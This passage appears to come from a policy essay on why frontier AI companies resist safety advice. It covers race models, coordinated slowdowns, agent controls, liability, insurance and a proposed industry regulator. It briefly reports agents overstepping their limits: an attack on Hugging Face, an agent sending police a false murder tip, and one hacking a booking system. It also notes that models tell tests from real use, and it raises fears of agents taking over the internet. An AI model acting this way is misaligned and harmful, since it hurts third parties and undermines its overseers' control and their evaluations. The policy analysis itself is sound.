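A tax reduces spending in both cases, while a second prize reduces it only if the loser doesn't have to earn the prize. Naudé and Dimitri recommended both. They thought higher spending would price weaker teams out of the race and that fewer teams would be safer, but they acknowledged that a second prize also makes an AGI more likely and public control more urgent. Their tax would be highest for the least friendly AGI. To set the tax, the government would need a reliable measure of friendliness, which nobody has, and it would collect the money only after someone had built the AGI.

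The model's most important omission is the catastrophe. Teams choose how much to spend but not how careful to be, and the losers suffer no harm if the winner's AGI turns out to be dangerous. In reality, a shared danger gives even a selfish company some reason to slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) partly accounts for this by subtracting the expected harm from a global catastrophe from the winner's reward.

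Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much the danger of a catastrophe would slow a race between three companies. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three stand to gain, but each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. It keeps the whole benefit of finishing a month sooner, which is worth 0.25% for getting the money earlier and 2.5% for better odds of winning the commercial prize. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if the delay reduces the danger, measured as the sum of the monthly risks, by about 8.3%, three times the combined benefit of 2.75%. A common rule that slowed all three equally would leave their odds of winning unchanged, so a reduction of 0.25% would be enough to justify the delay.

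The racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the chance is 6%.

These numbers are not evidence that competition explains how fast real companies move. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the contest to make the model's companies race at the assumed speed. The share of the extra risk attributed to the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. It is about 91% if Gan removes the contest first, and 39% if Gan first makes each company count all the danger it adds.

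The companies' own policies are better evidence. Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its general promise to pause, and OpenAI's framework has an exception for cases where a rival is less careful. Companies have an interest in blaming their rivals, but OpenAI wrote its exception before it needed it, which suggests it took competitive pressure seriously.

### Slowing down together

If competition is the problem, companies need to slow down together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed this in September, arguing that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a warning to the whole industry. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

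1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and has since begun working with such evaluators. The second step is legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and Amodei says some forms of it will need government support.

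A common speed limit may also need to be compulsory. In Gan's model, companies would not keep a voluntary pledge to observe it, because each would gain by speeding up again. Evaluators could detect breaches but not punish them. In November Amodei went further and outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic has also delayed a training run unilaterally, but in Gan's model one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone.

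Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive called for a slowdown. The proposal could still be right, but a limit that held every company in its current position would suit the leader best, and a company trying to catch up has less reason to agree to it.

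The White House accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI, and audits alone would not replace such a limit. In Gan's model, requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, partly because the companies respond by developing AI faster.

Governments could instead change what companies compete for. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that a regulator reward every developer whose model complies with its standard, then pair these developers to compete for an additional reward. This is also an all-pay contest, but developers put their effort into compliance. The reward would have to be large to matter next to the profits from leading the industry.

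Gan suggests removing the reward for getting ahead by having every company publish its capability findings immediately. No company could then keep a lead, so they would all slow to a common pace. Gan acknowledges that in practice companies would publish late and keep some research private. Foreign rivals would also read what they did publish.

### Missing methods

A company may also want to follow advice but have no good way to do it. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, June 2026) reports on interviews with 35 IBM developers who had built AI agents and tried to deal with the risks. Each developer chose one risk and drew a diagram of its causes, consequences and the controls their team had used.

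Many of these controls removed the features that made the product an agent. Fifteen developers restricted their agents' ability to adapt, for example by giving them preset actions or responses. Eight limited the agents' tools or surroundings, and seven required a person to approve or revise what the agents did. One team turned its agent into a "predefined workflow". Another developer complained that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". The Oracle AI had the same drawback, since limits that reduce the harm a system can do usually also make it less useful.

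The developers also lacked reliable ways to check whether their controls worked. Some wrote policies into the agent's instructions, but one developer said the agent could violate them, so they "are not really constraints". Nine said they had so little established guidance that they relied on their own judgement to identify risks.

Besides missing methods, 22 developers mentioned the engineering effort that controls require, 12 mentioned the loss of performance and nine mentioned a lack of time. Fifteen described risks that they thought were someone else's responsibility, often because another team had built the component. These figures include only developers who raised a subject in conversation, so more might have agreed if asked directly.

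Lee and colleagues studied one company and chose interviewees who had already worked on risk. They did not interview anyone about training a frontier model. Their findings are still relevant to frontier developers, who also sell agents and would face the same choice between a useful agent and a restricted one. The remedy is research on controls that leave agents useful, and on tests of whether those controls work. A law that required "effective" controls before anyone had them might mostly produce weaker products and more paperwork.

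### Uncertain evidence

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess, so policymakers can easily act too early or too late.

The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so they must decide for themselves which risk to take. In a foreword, India's technology minister praises it for highlighting "practical approaches" such as capability thresholds and if-then commitments, which could easily lead a reader to think the report recommends them. It provides evidence about those practices, but anyone who wants to recommend them has to supply the rest of the argument.

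How bad it is to act early depends on whether a government can later reverse its decision. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safeguard costs $10 million a year and protects against a danger that has a 20% chance of being real. If the danger is real, it would do $100 million of damage a year without the safeguard. A study will settle whether it is real in one year, and the government is planning for ten years.

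| Policy | Expected cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Wait for the study, then require the safeguard only if the danger is real | $38 million |
| Require the safeguard now, and drop it if the study finds no danger | $28 million |
| Require the safeguard now, with no way to drop it | $100 million |

Waiting costs $20 million in expected damage during the first year, plus a 20% chance of paying for the safeguard for the following nine years. Acting now replaces the $20 million in expected damage with a certain cost of $10 million. But if the government can't repeal the rule, it will probably pay for ten years of protection against a danger that does not exist. An expiry date would therefore address much of the worry about acting too early, at least where the safeguard is cheap compared with the possible harm.

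A government that waits for better evidence before acting could end up with worse evidence. Bengio and colleagues warn that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. Governments could likewise treat such uncertainty as a reason for caution.

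### No cost for ignoring advice

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company told the authorities months after the events, apparently because it had only recently found them in its logs. The White House responded with an order to report such incidents, which Kahn considered the closest the administration had come to requiring anything of frontier companies.

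Strict liability is one way to make carelessness expensive, because a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was not negligent. The law already applies this rule to some dangerous activities. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, which can badly hurt others however careful the people doing them are. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, makes a similar case after the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI reportedly took nearly a week to realise it had caused.

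Under the alternative, negligence, a victim has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable precautions. That is difficult when experts disagree about what the precautions should be and most of the evidence is inside the company. Strict liability removes the need for this proof. It also leaves a company liable if it followed a recommendation that didn't work, whereas under negligence the company could cite accepted practice in its defence.

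Kahn names three drawbacks of strict liability. It might not work, might curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The first is the most serious for AGI risk, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone. If a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $50 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $5 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

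The other two drawbacks follow from who controls the model. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot watch how people use them or take them back, so it might stop publishing them if it had to pay for every misuse. A developer that sells access to businesses might decide to run their services itself if it had to pay for their mistakes.

Courts would also have to divide the blame among several parties. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists the model's maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised the agent and the user who gave it the task. In one case it describes, an Australian asked an agent to get a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The user may not have expected the agent to commit a crime.

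*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that some members of the Trump administration favour liability because they think existing law would work better than new rules. But legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak, and there are few precedents on how careful a developer has to be. Because the threat of liability is so uncertain, it gives a company little help in deciding which safeguards to buy.

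Insurance could make companies pay for risk before an accident happens. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier companies form a mutual insurer, which would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Each company would then have a financial stake in its rivals' safety. The insurer could pay for larger accidents than any one member could, but not for the worst ones.

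### A referee for the industry

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed that the United States set up a standards body to vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). The proposed body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under a federal agency's supervision. The industry would fund the AI body, technical experts would staff it and the US government would oversee it (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog*, 2026).

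This would address two problems. A company that ignored the body's advice could lose permission to release its model, and it would lose less by complying because its rivals would face the same rules. In Gan's model, a common rule that slows everyone does much better than individual restraint. Experts could also update technical rules faster than a legislature can.

FINRA has power because brokers who deal with the public must join it, and it can fine or expel them. An AI body that companies could leave would have much less power. Industry funding would create the same conflict of interest that it does for auditors. An American body also could not slow a Chinese developer. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration might soon converge on a body of this kind, and argued that its effectiveness would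 depend on its design. The most important design choice is probably whether the body can block a release without the consent of the companies that fund it.

### When refusal is justified

Some recommendations are rejected for good reason. Amodei argues that the 2023 call to pause AI made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, and compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei heads a company that would have had to pause, so is not a neutral judge, and governments could have used the time to prepare even if researchers could not. Still, it is fair to ask what anyone would do with the extra time.

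In Gan's calculations, delay reduces danger only because safety research continues in the meantime. If researchers learned nothing, slower progress would mean more months spent with dangerous systems, and even a rule that applied to all the companies would not slow them down.

Good general advice can also be wrong for a particular product. Several of the IBM developers hid sensitive information in their agents' outputs, but one who built a banking agent noted that customers may need to see details such as a transaction ID. A scorecard that rewarded hiding all such data would lower that team's score for a sensible decision. Some advice is untested, and Naudé and Dimitri's second prize could speed up the race it was meant to make safer.

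A developer that rejects a recommendation can defend its decision more easily if it explains why. British corporate governance has long had a "comply or explain" rule, which lets a listed company depart from the code if it publishes its reasons. An AI developer could do the same and also state what would change its mind. Amodei's view of slowing down changed between 2023 and 2026 as the models changed, so a good reason for rejecting a recommendation can later stop applying. The rule's weakness is that a company can publish a bad explanation, so someone has to be willing to criticize it.

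### Which explanations fit the evidence

Competition best explains why companies resist advice that would delay a release, since they cite competition in their own policies. It is a less convincing explanation of why most safety frameworks don't mention internal audit, because an audit team costs little compared with training a frontier model, and a rival gains almost nothing by going without one.

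A lack of methods doesn't explain that gap either, because banks have had internal auditors for decades. It matters much more for controlling agents and estimating the probability of a catastrophe, where even the best companies scored badly in SaferAI's assessment.

Companies most likely fail to adopt familiar practices that require few resources because they face little consequence for going without them. Eleven of the 35 IBM developers considered the consequences of breaking regulations when they ranked risks, and six large companies agreed to form internal audit teams after the White House asked. Both facts are some evidence that pressure works, but neither proves it, since the companies may have been planning the teams anyway.

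Uncertain evidence is a better excuse for legislators than for developers, who know the most about their models and could publish more of what they know. It is currently impossible to tell how often refusal is justified, because companies seldom explain their omissions. The best-supported explanations are competition and the lack of penalties, which make each other worse because a company that takes an expensive precaution falls behind rivals that skip it without penalty. A penalty that applied to every company would also reduce the competitive advantage of skipping precautions.
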